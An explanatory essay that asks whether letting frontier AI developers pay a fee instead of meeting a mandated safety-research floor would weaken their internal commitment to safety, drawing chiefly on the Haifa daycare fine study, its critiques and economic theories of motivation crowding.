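# Would letting AI developers pay instead of doing safety work weaken their own commitment to safety?

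## What would it mean to pay instead of doing safety work?

A safety floor is a legal minimum for safety research at companies developing advanced AI. A floor of 20%, for example, would require each company to devote at least a fifth of its research staff, computing power or budget to that research. Legislators could make the floor strict, so that each company has to do the work itself. Or they could add a payment option, letting a company that falls short pay a fee, buy credits from another company or fund research elsewhere. Economists have familiar reasons to like the payment option, but it may lead people inside the company to see safety as just another expense and care about it less than they did before the law put a price on it.

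### Frontier developers and the case for a floor

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes frontier AI models as large, general-purpose systems that learn from vast datasets and serve many different applications. Companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are frontier AI developers. Lawmakers need a more precise definition and tend to base it on size. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework for federal rules would cover only companies that make very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion.

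Safety research at such a company includes several kinds of work. Some staff attack a model on purpose to see what harmful things it will do (red-teaming). Others study the computations inside the model (interpretability), use one model to audit another's behaviour, or build safeguards against misuse. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. The legal scholar Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that this work is hard to separate from the rest, because scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general capability, which lets a company present ordinary progress as progress on safety. This is a problem for any floor, because somebody has to measure how much safety work was done. It is also a problem for a payment option, because a regulator has to measure a shortfall before charging for it.

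A company left alone would do too little safety work, partly because it is racing its rivals. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), a firm that unilaterally moves computing power and capital from capabilities to safety risks losing ground, since the first to market may win customers, investment and even geopolitical leverage. A second cause, according to Lawfare, is that a firm can never pay more in damages than it owns. Past that point, further precautions save it nothing, and the victims of an accident bear the rest of the loss.

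A common floor would ease the first problem. If every rival has to give up the same share of its research, none of them loses its place by complying. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capability, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). They were discussing pace rather than research shares, but these firms do seem to prefer slowing down together to slowing down alone.

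### Proposals and laws up to December 2026

In October 2023, a group that included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate asked companies and governments to give at least a third of their AI research funding to safety and ethical use, as Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023) reported. A more recent proposal is *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026). The ECI is an index of model capability, on which ptd puts OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where, on ptd's reading, safety often takes 20–30% of capital costs at the low end. This is a loose basis for a research quota, because those costs cover structures such as containment buildings rather than research, but round numbers in this debate often have no basis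 at all.

The closest legislative proposal to a safety floor is California state senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), it would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and submit to independent verification. KALW doesn't give the percentage or mention an option to pay instead. It also describes the bill as forthcoming in the headline but already introduced in the text, so the bill's formal status was unclear in late October.

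Existing laws take a different approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) adds two newer Californian statutes, one creating a voluntary tier of accredited auditors and the other a register of AI auditors, and notes that nothing in state law yet sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 do propose safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

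Congress was considering three serious bills in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic's draft bill would require testing, published safety plans, incident reports and outside review. These duties govern what a developer must test and disclose but don't dictate how it divides its research budget.

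By December 2026, a safety floor had got only as far as one state senator's bill. No known law or formal proposal would let an AI developer pay instead of meeting one. The closest ideas are tax schemes. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) combines a tax credit for safety research with penalties for unsafe development, and would redistribute the revenue from the penalties. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to grant a 25% credit on AI security research, which a company could claim only if it exceeded its previous year's spending and published its findings. Such a credit rewards companies for doing more without charging those that do less. There is also no known study of how payment affects motivation inside an AI developer, so the evidence has to come from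 other people and industries, and its value depends on how closely they resemble an AI developer.

### Three ways to pay

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research effort, where a unit might be one per cent of its research staff. The floor for safety work is 20 units, and the developer does 12, so it is 8 short.

Under a fee, a developer whose own safety work, s, is below the required floor, F, pays the government a buy-out price, p, for each missing unit. The total payment is p × (F − s), so a developer that is eight units short pays $40 million if the price is $5 million a unit. The payment funds no extra safety research unless the government chooses to buy some.

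Under tradable credits, the developer buys credits from a rival of the same size that has done more safety work than required. A rival that has done 28 units can sell 8 as credits. Together the two companies do 40 units, the same total as under a strict floor, but one does 28 and the other 12.

With an outside fund, the developer pays for research at universities or non-profit institutes. If the money buys as much there as it would have in-house, the company does 12 units of safety work and outside researchers do 8.

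A company that cared only about money would treat all three the same way. It would keep doing its own safety work as long as the next unit cost less than the buy-out price. That cost includes the capability research the company would give up. Our developer stops at 12 units because the thirteenth would cost it more than $5 million.

### Why let anyone pay?

The textbook argument for letting developers pay is that it lowers the total cost of safety work. Suppose a further unit of safety work costs the first developer $7 million, because its researchers are badly needed elsewhere, and costs its rival $4 million. Under a strict floor, the first developer has to do 8 more units itself, which costs $56 million. If the rival does those 8 units instead, they cost $32 million, so the two firms together save $24 million and the same amount of safety work gets done. If the first developer pays its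 rival $5 million per unit through credits, it gets $16 million of that saving and the rival gets $8 million.

A young company may also be unable to hire twenty good safety researchers in a year, and under a strict floor it might relabel ordinary engineers as safety researchers instead. Arbel counts such "safety-washing" among the main challenges for his tax proposals. A payment option does not remove the temptation, since each relabelled engineer still saves the company the buy-out price, but it limits how much the company gains by relabelling.

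Developers' payments could also fund safety research outside the companies. A forum essay, *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, suggests that new taxes on AI companies could pay for non-profit safety research, and argues that total spending should be easy to raise because so few safety researchers exist. But that scarcity also means that a fund that doubled its grants in a year probably couldn't double the number of people able to use them well. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in making the case for its tax credit, observed that the leading developers have the money, the expertise and the most access to the cutting edge. The same amount of safety work in a university department may therefore not replace work done with access to an unreleased model.

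In his essay on rewards, Arbel argues that AI developers are already rich, and that what matters is how a research director assigns the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. He makes this point in favour of tax credits, but it applies to all three forms of payment. If he is right, a small buy-out price would raise revenue but change very little, because no director would notice it.

### Work that moves and motivation that falls

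Internal commitment is the part of a developer's safety effort that comes from the convictions and norms of its staff and leaders, rather than from outside rewards or penalties. Crowding out happens when a payment, fine or price reduces this kind of moral or intrinsic motivation, and crowding in happens when it increases it. The standard example of crowding out is a study of Israeli daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. The worry is that a payment option would similarly weaken the motivation of the people who decide how much safety work a developer does.

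Crowding out is easy to confuse with a simple reduction in the company's own safety work. When our developer does 12 units and pays for 8, the 8 units that a strict floor would have kept in-house are done elsewhere or not at all. That may be bad, because fewer safety researchers will be present when the company decides whether to release a model. But it would be just as bad if everyone at the company cared about safety as much as before, so it isn't evidence of crowding out. Conversely, commitment can weaken while the company still does its 12 units, if staff now do them to satisfy the auditor.

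A rough test can help separate a response to the price from a loss of motivation. A fee makes each unit of safety work that a company skips more expensive than it was without the rule, so a company that cared only about money would do at least as much safety work as before. If its own work drops below the old level, the price alone cannot explain the drop, and a loss of motivation becomes a serious possibility. There are other possible explanations, though. A company that pays into an outside fund may cut its own projects because the fund now supplies results it can use, or it may have done safety work for its reputation and found that paying helps its reputation just as much.

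### What safety culture adds

Counting units misses much of what people mean when they say that a company takes safety seriously. The rest is usually called safety culture, a term from the nuclear industry. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but did not define it. The group's later report, *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991), defines it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". For an AI developer, safety culture means the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight safety gets against other goals.

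INSAG-4 divides safety culture into a framework, which is management's job, and the response of staff at all levels to that framework. It says good practices are necessary but not sufficient if people apply them mechanically. INSAG-4 expects every organisation to reply that it already does all this, so it lists tangible signs to look for. Several concern what may be called the standing of a safety team, meaning its budget, its access to decisions and its power to delay or stop work. In an organisation that shows these signs, safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary. If the organisation is large, it has independent internal units that monitor safety and report to senior management. Its staff are numerous and experienced enough to work without undue haste, with help from consultants or contractors as necessary.

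That last provision comes close to the present question. INSAG-4 allows outside help to supplement a competent staff, while a payment option would allow it to replace part of one. The comparison is limited because INSAG-4 is mainly about running plants, where a lapse on a single shift can cause an accident, whereas a safety floor concerns research, some of which outsiders can do well. A developer could pay instead of doing a few units of published interpretability work without harming its habits, but paying instead of keeping a team to test its own models before release would be more likely to harm them.

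### Compared with what?

Whether a payment option weakens commitment, and whether that matters, depends on what the option is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that our developer did 10 units of safety work before any law, all out of conviction. Once the payable floor is introduced, it does 5 units because of the buy-out price and only 7 out of conviction, which gives the 12 units in the example.

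| Situation | Units from internal commitment | Units the rule adds | Safety work inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Payable floor | 7 | 5 | 12, plus payment for 8 |
| Strict floor, if commitment holds | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| After repeal of the payable floor, if commitment does not recover | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The payable floor produces two more units of safety work than no rule at all, even though it crowds out three. A rule can therefore crowd out some safety work and still increase the total. The total falls only if the loss of commitment removes more work than the price adds, which is a much stronger claim than that some commitment is lost.

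A legislator who has already decided on a floor still has to choose between one that companies can pay to avoid and a strict one. Here the payable floor produces eight fewer units of safety work inside the company than the strict floor, and whether that is a real loss depends on what the payment buys. The row for the strict floor is generous, however, because it assumes that forcing people to do safety work doesn't weaken their commitment to it, when they may resent an order as much as a price.

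The last row compares the developer under the payable floor with the same developer after repeal. The company would return to 10 units of safety work if its commitment recovered, but would do only 7 if it didn't. In that case, a law meant to increase safety work would have left the company doing less than before the law passed. Repeal is a real possibility, particularly for a state law. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

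## What did the daycare fine study find, and does it hold up?

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested the usual assumption among economists and psychologists that penalising a behaviour makes people do less of it. They introduced a fine for late collection at daycares in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children late. Lateness then increased, and it continued after the fine was removed.

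### Ten centres and a small fine

The study ran from January to June 1998 in ten private daycare centres in one part of the city. A typical centre had about 35 children, aged one to four, and charged 1,400 shekels (about $380) a month for each. The contract set closing time at 4 p.m. but did not specify what would happen if a parent came later. In practice, a teacher waited with the child. Teachers took turns doing this for no extra pay. Parents rarely came after 4:30.

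The researchers counted late pickups at ten daycare centres for 20 weeks. At the start of week 5, six of the centres, chosen at random, put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They added the fines to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner rather than to the teacher who had stayed behind. At the start of week 17 they withdrew the fine, and managers told any parent who asked that it had been a trial. The other four centres never had a fine.

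The ten-shekel fine was then worth about $2.70. A parking fine was 75 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent who came half an hour late paid about as much as half an hour of babysitting cost, or slightly more.

Gneezy and Rustichini give figures for each centre, which average out as follows.

| Period | Late pickups per week, centres with the fine | Late pickups per week, centres without it |
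|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups at the six fined centres rose for three or four weeks and settled at about twice the old level. By the last month, each of the six had between 1.9 and 2.6 times as many as at the start, while none of the four centres without a fine had more than before. If the fine had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 210 chance that the fined centres were exactly the six with the largest increases. Two other centres dropped out because their records were incomplete, which makes that figure slightly less reliable, but chance is still a poor explanation.

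Late pickups doubled from a low base. A centre with 34 children has about 170 pickups in a five-day week, so roughly 5% were late before the fine, 10% during it and 11% afterwards. Even when lateness cost only ten shekels, parents came on time about nine times in ten, perhaps because most had no use for the extra half hour or because most still felt they ought to be punctual. People who retell the study tend to leave out that the fine changed only a minority of pickups.

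### Why did lateness rise?

Parents came late more often after the fine was introduced, even though lateness now cost them money. Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation was that parents hadn't known what would happen if they came late too often, and learned this from the fine. On this explanation, parents were as considerate as before, even though the increase in lateness looks like a loss of moral motivation.

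The study models this as a game between one owner and a group of parents. Half of owners are severe and can expel a child, and the other half are mild and can only charge a fine. Parents don't know which type they have. Either type can also do nothing, and because acting is a burden, the owner puts up with small delays. In each period the owner moves first, then every parent decides how late to be. A parent's gain from being late is (v − f) × delay, where v is the value to the parent of a unit of delay and f is the fine for it. The game assumes that v is larger than f, so being late is worth the fine.

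Suppose a unit of delay is worth 15 shekels to a parent and losing his place would cost him 3,000. Before the fine, parents keep their delays just low enough that either type of owner will tolerate them. A parent who goes one unit further gains 15 shekels now, and more later if the owner turns out to be mild. But he also runs a 50% risk of expulsion, with an expected cost of 1,500 shekels, so he stays within the limit.

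Then the owner introduces a fine of 10 shekels. A severe owner who had lost patience would have expelled somebody, so parents conclude this one is mild. They stop fearing expulsion, and because each unit of delay still gains them 5 shekels after the fine, they come as late as they can. When the owner drops the fine, the gain goes back up to 15. Parents still believe she is mild, so they have no reason to become punctual again.

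This fits the low lateness at the start, the rise, and the failure to fall back. It fits the details less well, because parents in the game jump straight to the maximum delay, whereas in Haifa lateness grew over several weeks and levelled off at about one pickup in ten. Gneezy and Rustichini reply that real parents gradually tested how much lateness the centres would tolerate. The fine itself was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers introduced it in Haifa, whereas owners in the game never introduce one while parents keep to the limit.

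Their next explanation is that parents' lateness depends on whether they expect other parents to be late. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses almost nothing by waiting for a second, so a parent who expects others to be late does little extra harm by being late too. A centre could therefore settle into a habit of punctuality or a habit of lateness, and the fine may have moved six centres from the first to the second. Removing the fine would not reverse the change. Under this explanation too, parents may care about the teacher as much as they did before the fine.

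Only the remaining explanation involves crowding out. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that they shouldn't take advantage of. The fine may then have turned it into a service, which they could buy as much of as they liked without feeling guilty. Gneezy and Rustichini needed three social norms for this explanation: that people should show restraint with favours but needn't with purchases, that a fine counts as a price, and, to explain the last four weeks, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admitted that using three norms to explain three facts was not ideal. They also found it odd that parents who had learned the new habit in two or three weeks showed no sign of unlearning it in four.

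They concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the information explanation or the social one was right. The paper's title favours the social one, which is the version most people remember. The difference matters for policy. If parents had merely stopped fearing something worse, an owner could have prevented the rise by stating in the notice that repeatedly late families would lose their place. Such a warning would do much less to restore a feeling of obligation.

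### When a small payment is worse than none

Gneezy and Rustichini had some further evidence for the social explanation, from an experiment published as *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They paid 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels each to take a 50-question test similar to an IQ test, and chose questions on which effort would matter more than knowledge. One group of 40 was told nothing about further payment. The other three groups of 40 earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The working paper (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) gives the individual results.

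The unpaid group averaged 28.4 correct answers. The group offered 0.1 shekels, about three US cents, averaged 23.1, while the groups offered 1 and 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1. People did worse with a tiny payment than with none, but better with a larger one. Gneezy and Rustichini took this to mean that any mention of payment turns a task into a market exchange, in which people ask whether the pay is worth the effort.

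The gap between the unpaid group and the lowest-paid group is less secure than it looks from the averages. In the original study's own test, a difference that large would arise by chance about nine times in a hundred. Much of it comes from students who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 lowest-paid students got fewer than 16 answers right, against six in the unpaid group, and without these students the difference is no longer statistically significant. Rydval and Ortmann, in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, reanalysed the scores and found much more variation within each pay group than between groups. They thought that the students at the bottom of the lowest-paid group had refused to perform, possibly because the offer insulted them. Five shekels for a perfect score may therefore have annoyed people without changing how they saw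 a duty.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing moral motivation. On Israel's charity days, pairs of high-school students collect money door to door. Gneezy and Rustichini gave every pair a talk on the importance of the cause, then promised some pairs 1% of what they collected, others 10%, and the rest nothing. The unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those on 1% collected 154, and those on 10% collected 219. On the test, well-paid students had comfortably outperformed unpaid ones, but in the charity collection even the 10% rate only brought the average back to roughly the unpaid level. The low average in the 1% group was again due in large part to pairs who collected little or nothing, although the ten best pairs on 1% also collected clearly less than the ten best unpaid pairs.

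Gneezy and Rustichini then asked other students to play the employer. Each of 53 students would earn a shekel for every correct answer by a partner taking the test, and could choose whether to give the partner a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay, which cost them money and, judging by the test results, made their partner perform worse. In the charity version, 19 out of 25 made the same mistake. People apparently don't foresee that a small payment can backfire, which is a reason for caution about any study that asks them to predict the effect of one.

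### Doubts about the records

The best-known critic of the daycare study is the Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who discussed it in his essay *Discussion of "behavioral economics"* (2006). In passages that the economics site Econlib quoted in 2005, he wrote that he knew Israel as a country where people rarely enforce rules and found it hard to believe that the experiment had gone as described. He looked into the data collection and reported that nobody had tried to check the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. He blamed journal referees for trusting authors' data too much, other economists for publicising the result without scrutiny, and himself for not having written a comment. In one of the descriptions he quoted, the behavioural economist Colin Camerer wrongly described the fine as a charge for every minute of lateness.

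Nick Brown, a psychologist known for finding errors in published research, raised the matter again in 2024. According to Brown, the authors had promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the centres' staff but then lost the list of names. Brown also noticed that the number of children in each centre seems to stay the same for all 20 weeks, with no arrivals, departures or illness.

Brown's point about the number of children is fairly weak. The paper gives a single figure for each centre, which is the normal way to report enrolment, and doesn't claim that every child attended every day. Changes in attendance also could not have doubled the number of late pickups, since a centre could take at most 35 children, or a few more in exceptional cases.

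Rubinstein's complaint about the records is more serious. Managers went home at one o'clock, so somebody else must have noted who was late at four. A fine also gives staff a reason to write down every late parent, because they now have to bill them. If staff had been less careful before, part of the increase would come from better record-keeping. But the count stayed high after the fine ended, when staff no longer had bills to prepare. The criticisms don't show that the data are wrong, but they do show that outsiders couldn't check them, which is a concern because so many people rely on the study.

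### The authors try again

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) answered some of this in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, a follow-up never published in a journal. They again used ten centres, with four as controls, and a fine of 10 shekels, this time over 18 weeks. They took up several of Rubinstein's suggestions, and the managers agreed to let him call and ask about the study. One of the two researchers also interviewed some parents, who confirmed that the centres had collected the fine at the end of the month.

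The pattern was the same. Lateness stayed level in the control centres and rose in the fined centres. It rose further after the fine ended, and that further rise was statistically significant, which it had not been in the first study.

The follow-up also tracked individual families. Those who were often late before the fine were often late afterwards, and in the fined centres their lateness increased more than that of other families. This suggests that the fine mainly removed a restraint on people who already had a use for the extra time. It doesn't show whether that restraint was fear or guilt, since either would have affected the same families. The follow-up also doesn't report whether the increase was larger in proportion or only in number. For example, a family that goes from four late pickups to eight has added more than a family that goes from one to two, though both have doubled.

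According to the note, the centres belonged to a private organisation that recommended either no fine or a fine of 10 shekels. Ten shekels was therefore a normal price for lateness in these centres, and a parent who knew about the recommendation wouldn't have learned much from seeing the notice. This fits poorly with the game of mild and severe owners.

The follow-up is a limited check on the original study, mainly because it comes from the same two people. It is also only a few pages long, consists mostly of graphs, and is inconsistent about whether the fine began in the fourth week or the fifth. An independent replication in real daycare centres would be much stronger evidence.

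### Asking people what they would do

The closest thing to an independent replication is a pair of survey experiments in *Is a fine still a price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited people through Amazon's MTurk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine being a parent at a daycare centre. A second survey asked about declaring income for tax, because Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested that tougher tax enforcement might backfire in the same way. Some respondents read about one of two fines, and others read about a measure that appealed to social norms. Respondents then said how they would behave, how they thought others would behave and which reasons mattered to them.

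The imaginary fines worked as deterrents. Respondents expected that both they and other people would be late less often and declare their taxes more honestly. When the fine ended, their answers went back to where they had started. Metcalf and colleagues also found very little of the shift in moral attitudes that would point to crowding out, although the same respondents did react to the appeal to social norms.

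Results like these count against the idea that people consciously think "I have paid, so I may". If that thought came easily, some sign of it should have appeared in the reasons respondents gave. The results also weaken any claim that fines usually backfire.

The surveys can't show that lateness failed to rise in Haifa. Parents there took weeks to change their habits as they watched what the centre and other parents did, which someone reading a short story on a screen can't do. Respondents may also describe how they would like to behave. People who do online tasks for small sums may be unusually sensitive to small sums. In the earlier experiments, the students who played the employer were confident but wrong about how a small payment would affect somebody else. The surveys and the field study are compatible if people sincerely expect a fine to keep them punctual but then, on a busy afternoon,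 find ten shekels too little to make them hurry.

Lateness seems more likely than not to have risen in those centres after the fine. The increase was large, it appeared in every fined centre, and the authors reported it twice. The claim that it rose because parents felt less obliged to the teachers is much weaker, and the data did not establish it.

### A parent and a developer

A developer facing a buy-out price would resemble the Haifa parents in some respects. The parents had an obligation with no stated penalty. AI developers have a similarly vague duty to do safety research, and nobody knows exactly how governments, customers or their own staff would react if they did much less of it. A buy-out price of $5 million a unit would replace part of that uncertainty with a known cost. If the information explanation is right, this alone could reduce safety work, even at a company whose leaders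 had only worried about the consequences of doing less.

The price could also be low compared with the benefit, as ten shekels was for parents who valued an extra half hour at more than that.

In Haifa, the teacher waited with the children of late parents, but the owner received the fine. A payment option would similarly leave the public with the extra risk while someone else received the money. Who receives the money may affect how people see the payment. In an experiment reported in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) found that punishment that can benefit the punisher reduces the stigma of selfish behaviour. A fee that funded the regulator's own budget would be the closest case. Renaming the payment would probably not help much. In the experiment in the working paper *Fee vs Fine*, some participants took more money from others once there was a penalty and some stopped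 taking it, and the crowding out was similar whether the penalty was called a fee or a fine.

However, a buy-out price rises with every missing unit, while the daycare fine was flat. A parent who was eleven minutes late could stay away for another twenty minutes at no extra charge. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that at the start of the year many American centres announce a large fee in proportion to the delay, and that these centres seem to have few late parents, but this is based only on casual observation. There is better evidence that raising an existing fine deters people. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, whose data include Israeli drivers, found that far fewer drivers ran red lights when the fine went up. If the harm comes from first putting a low price on a duty, it is risky for a legislator to start low and plan to raise the price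 later.

A shortfall in safety work would also be harder to detect, because a developer can hide it by relabelling its work, whereas a teacher can see at once that a parent is late. At a daycare, the same parent decides to be late, pays the fine and feels the guilt. In a company, the executive who approves the payment may never have shared the convictions of the researchers whose work it replaces.

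There is little evidence on what happens after a fine is removed. The Haifa researchers observed parents for four weeks after the fine ended, and for about three weeks in the follow-up. That is long enough to show that lateness did not fall back at once, but too short to show whether the effect would last the year or more over which a company reconsiders its research budget.

Both daycare studies compared a small fine with no fine, which is like comparing a payable floor with no floor. No centre tried the equivalent of a strict floor, such as no longer accepting children whose parents were repeatedly late.

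## How could an option to pay weaken a duty?

The daycare studies found that lateness rose but did not establish why. The reason matters for a safety floor because a regulator would respond differently if developers had misread a low price than if their staff resented taking orders. Before asking how a price affects people's motives, though, it helps to ask whether a charge for falling short of a duty is a price at all.

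### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal scholar Cooter (1984) distinguished sanctions, which punish people for doing what the law forbids, from prices, which people pay for doing what the law allows. *Prices and Sanctions?*, a teaching summary from Living Economics, illustrates the difference with driving. Many people see a parking fine as the price of a convenience, but a fine for drunk driving is a sanction, because nobody should drive drunk however willing they are to pay.

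A sanction also makes the cost of misbehaving jump as soon as a company breaks the law, whereas a price adds a little for each further unit of shortfall and lets the company stop wherever suits it. If a strict floor requires 20 units of safety work, a developer owes nothing if it does 20 but has broken the law if it does 19, so most developers will do the twentieth unit even if it is expensive.

Cooter thought that the choice between charging for harmful behavior and forbidding it should depend on what officials know. If they can estimate the harm fairly accurately, they should charge for it and let people decide. If they know how people ought to behave but can't price the harm from falling short, they should forbid falling short. Officials setting a safety floor would be poorly equipped to do either, because they can't say how much harm a missing unit of interpretability research does, and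 there is little basis for any of the shares that people have proposed.

Companies won't necessarily treat a charge the way the law labels it. A strict floor that the government enforces only with a small fine would be a payable floor in practice. Migotti (2024), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, accepts that it is easy to make certain penalties look just like prices, but rejects the argument that the two are equivalent because both attach costs to actions. One practical difference is that a company that pays the same penalty every year is a repeat offender, which gives a regulator grounds for more drastic action, while a company that pays a buy-out price every year is using the law as intended.

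### Fees and fines

In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel makes a similar distinction between fines and fees, but bases it on moral meaning. People who impose a fine express disapproval, whereas a fee is just a price and implies no judgement of whoever pays it. Sandel imagines a rich hiker who leaves his beer cans in the Grand Canyon and treats the littering fine as the cost of not carrying them out. Sandel thinks the hiker has done wrong even though he pays in full, because paying doesn't entitle anyone to use the canyon as a rubbish tip.

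If developers could pay instead of doing safety work, the charge for not doing it would be a fee. An executive who paid it would break no rule and could reasonably treat the shortfall as a business decision.

Sandel also claims that a price can damage the meaning of something even if behaviour stays the same or improves. A child who earns money for each book may read more and still learn to think of reading as a chore. Suppose two developers each do 12 of the 20 units of safety work required and pay for the rest. Managers at the first see the shortfall as a failure they must put right, while managers at the second think they have bought the right to fall short. Both companies do the same safety work, but on Sandel's view the second has lost something valuable.

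This is a claim about how people ought to regard their duties, so measuring how much safety work gets done couldn't refute it. For the same reason, it is less useful to a legislator who mainly wants fewer accidents, unless the two groups of managers would eventually act differently, for example when they meet a danger that the floor doesn't cover.

It is also unclear how much moral meaning a safety floor has for a payment option to weaken. Hardly anyone believes in a moral duty to spend exactly a fifth of a research budget on safety. The older and more serious duty is not to endanger the public, and a payment option doesn't let companies pay to escape it. The danger is that people inside a company will confuse the two and feel that paying for the missing research has dealt with the risk.

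### What people learn from a price

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, start from the observation that whoever sets a reward often knows something that the person receiving it doesn't. In their simplest model, a manager knows how unpleasant a task is, while a worker has only a vague impression. The worker does the task if

θ × (V + b) ≥ expected cost,

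where θ is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to him, and b is a bonus for succeeding. A manager who knows that the task is unpleasant worries that the worker will have heard as much, so she offers a bigger bonus. The worker can see why she might do this, and a big bonus therefore makes him think worse of the task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is certain and worth 10 to the worker. With no bonus, he expects the burden of the task to be 8, so he does it. A bonus of 3 leads him to think the burden is closer to 12. He still does the task, because success and the bonus are together worth 13, but if the manager drops the bonus next time, the worker will refuse. A reward can therefore work while it lasts and leave motivation lower afterwards. This fits the fact that lateness in Haifa persisted after the fine ended better than it fits the rise in lateness during the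 fine.

In this model, the hidden information is about the task or the worker's ability, not about how serious it is to break a rule. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a heavy punishment for smoking suggests to a child that smoking must be enjoyable. A high buy-out price might also suggest that skipping safety work is very profitable, but developers already know that.

*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) comes closer to the present case. It describes a lawmaker who knows more than the public about either how much an action harms others or how well most people already behave. If she knows more about the harm, people infer from a tough law that the harm is large, and they become more willing to avoid causing it. If she knows more about behaviour, a mild law encourages people to comply, because they infer that most others do so without much pressure.

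A low buy-out price could therefore weaken developers' sense of duty if they take it to mean that officials think skipping a unit of safety work does little harm. It could strengthen that sense of duty if they conclude that officials think most of the industry is already doing enough. A high price could likewise strengthen commitment by persuading developers that the harm is serious, or weaken it by persuading them that their rivals are cheating.

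None of this happens unless whoever sets the price knows something the others don't, which is doubtful here. A researcher who has spent years studying how models deceive their users is unlikely to change her mind about the danger because a government department chose $5 million rather than $10 million. But a regulator that inspects every developer would know more than any of them about what the others are doing, so people might learn more from the price about the industry's norms than about the risk.

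An experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013), which Bénabou and Tirole describe, suggests how to test for this mechanism. Players in pairs chose how much effort to make, and the result depended on the lower of the two efforts. Effort rose when the experimenter imposed penalties for shirking. But when a third party who had watched the previous round chose to impose them, players who had worked hard became pessimistic about their partners and cut their own effort. The equivalent test for AI developers would compare a price set by a fixed formula with the same price set by officials who had just inspected the industry. If commitment fell equally in both cases, the reason could not be what people learned from the price.

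### Who gets credit for good behaviour?

A payment option could also make safety work less admirable. Without that option, colleagues and customers may take a developer's safety research as a sign that its leaders care about safety. If any additional research also reduces the fee the company owes, they can't be sure whether its leaders care or want to save money.

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, turn this into a model in which each person chooses an amount, a, of some good activity to make the following as large as possible:

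(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + μ_a × E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y × E(v_y | a, y)

The terms have these meanings:

- v_a is how much the person values each unit of the activity for its own sake.
- y is the material reward per unit, and v_y is how much the person cares about money, so v_y × y is what the reward is worth to them.
- C(a) is the cost of the activity in time and effort.
- E(v_a | a, y) is how public-spirited observers think the person is, having seen both what they did and what they earned for it. μ_a is how much the person cares about this opinion, and it is larger when more people are watching.
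- E(v_y | a, y) is how greedy observers think the person is, and μ_y is how much the person minds.

The model applies to a buy-out price because charging for each missing unit of safety work has the same effect at the margin as rewarding each unit done. If the price is $5 million per unit, a developer that does one more unit avoids paying $5 million.

When there is no reward, the amount people do depends on how much they value the activity, so observers can judge public spirit directly. Once there is a reward, they see only the combined effect of public spirit and interest in money. In the simplest case, where the two are unrelated, the share of any unusually high effort that observers put down to public spirit is

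1 / (1 + y² × σ_y² / σ_a²),

where σ_y and σ_a measure how much people differ in their interest in money and in their public spirit. If people differ equally in both, observers give full credit when there is no reward, half credit when the reward is 1, and only a fifth when it is 2.

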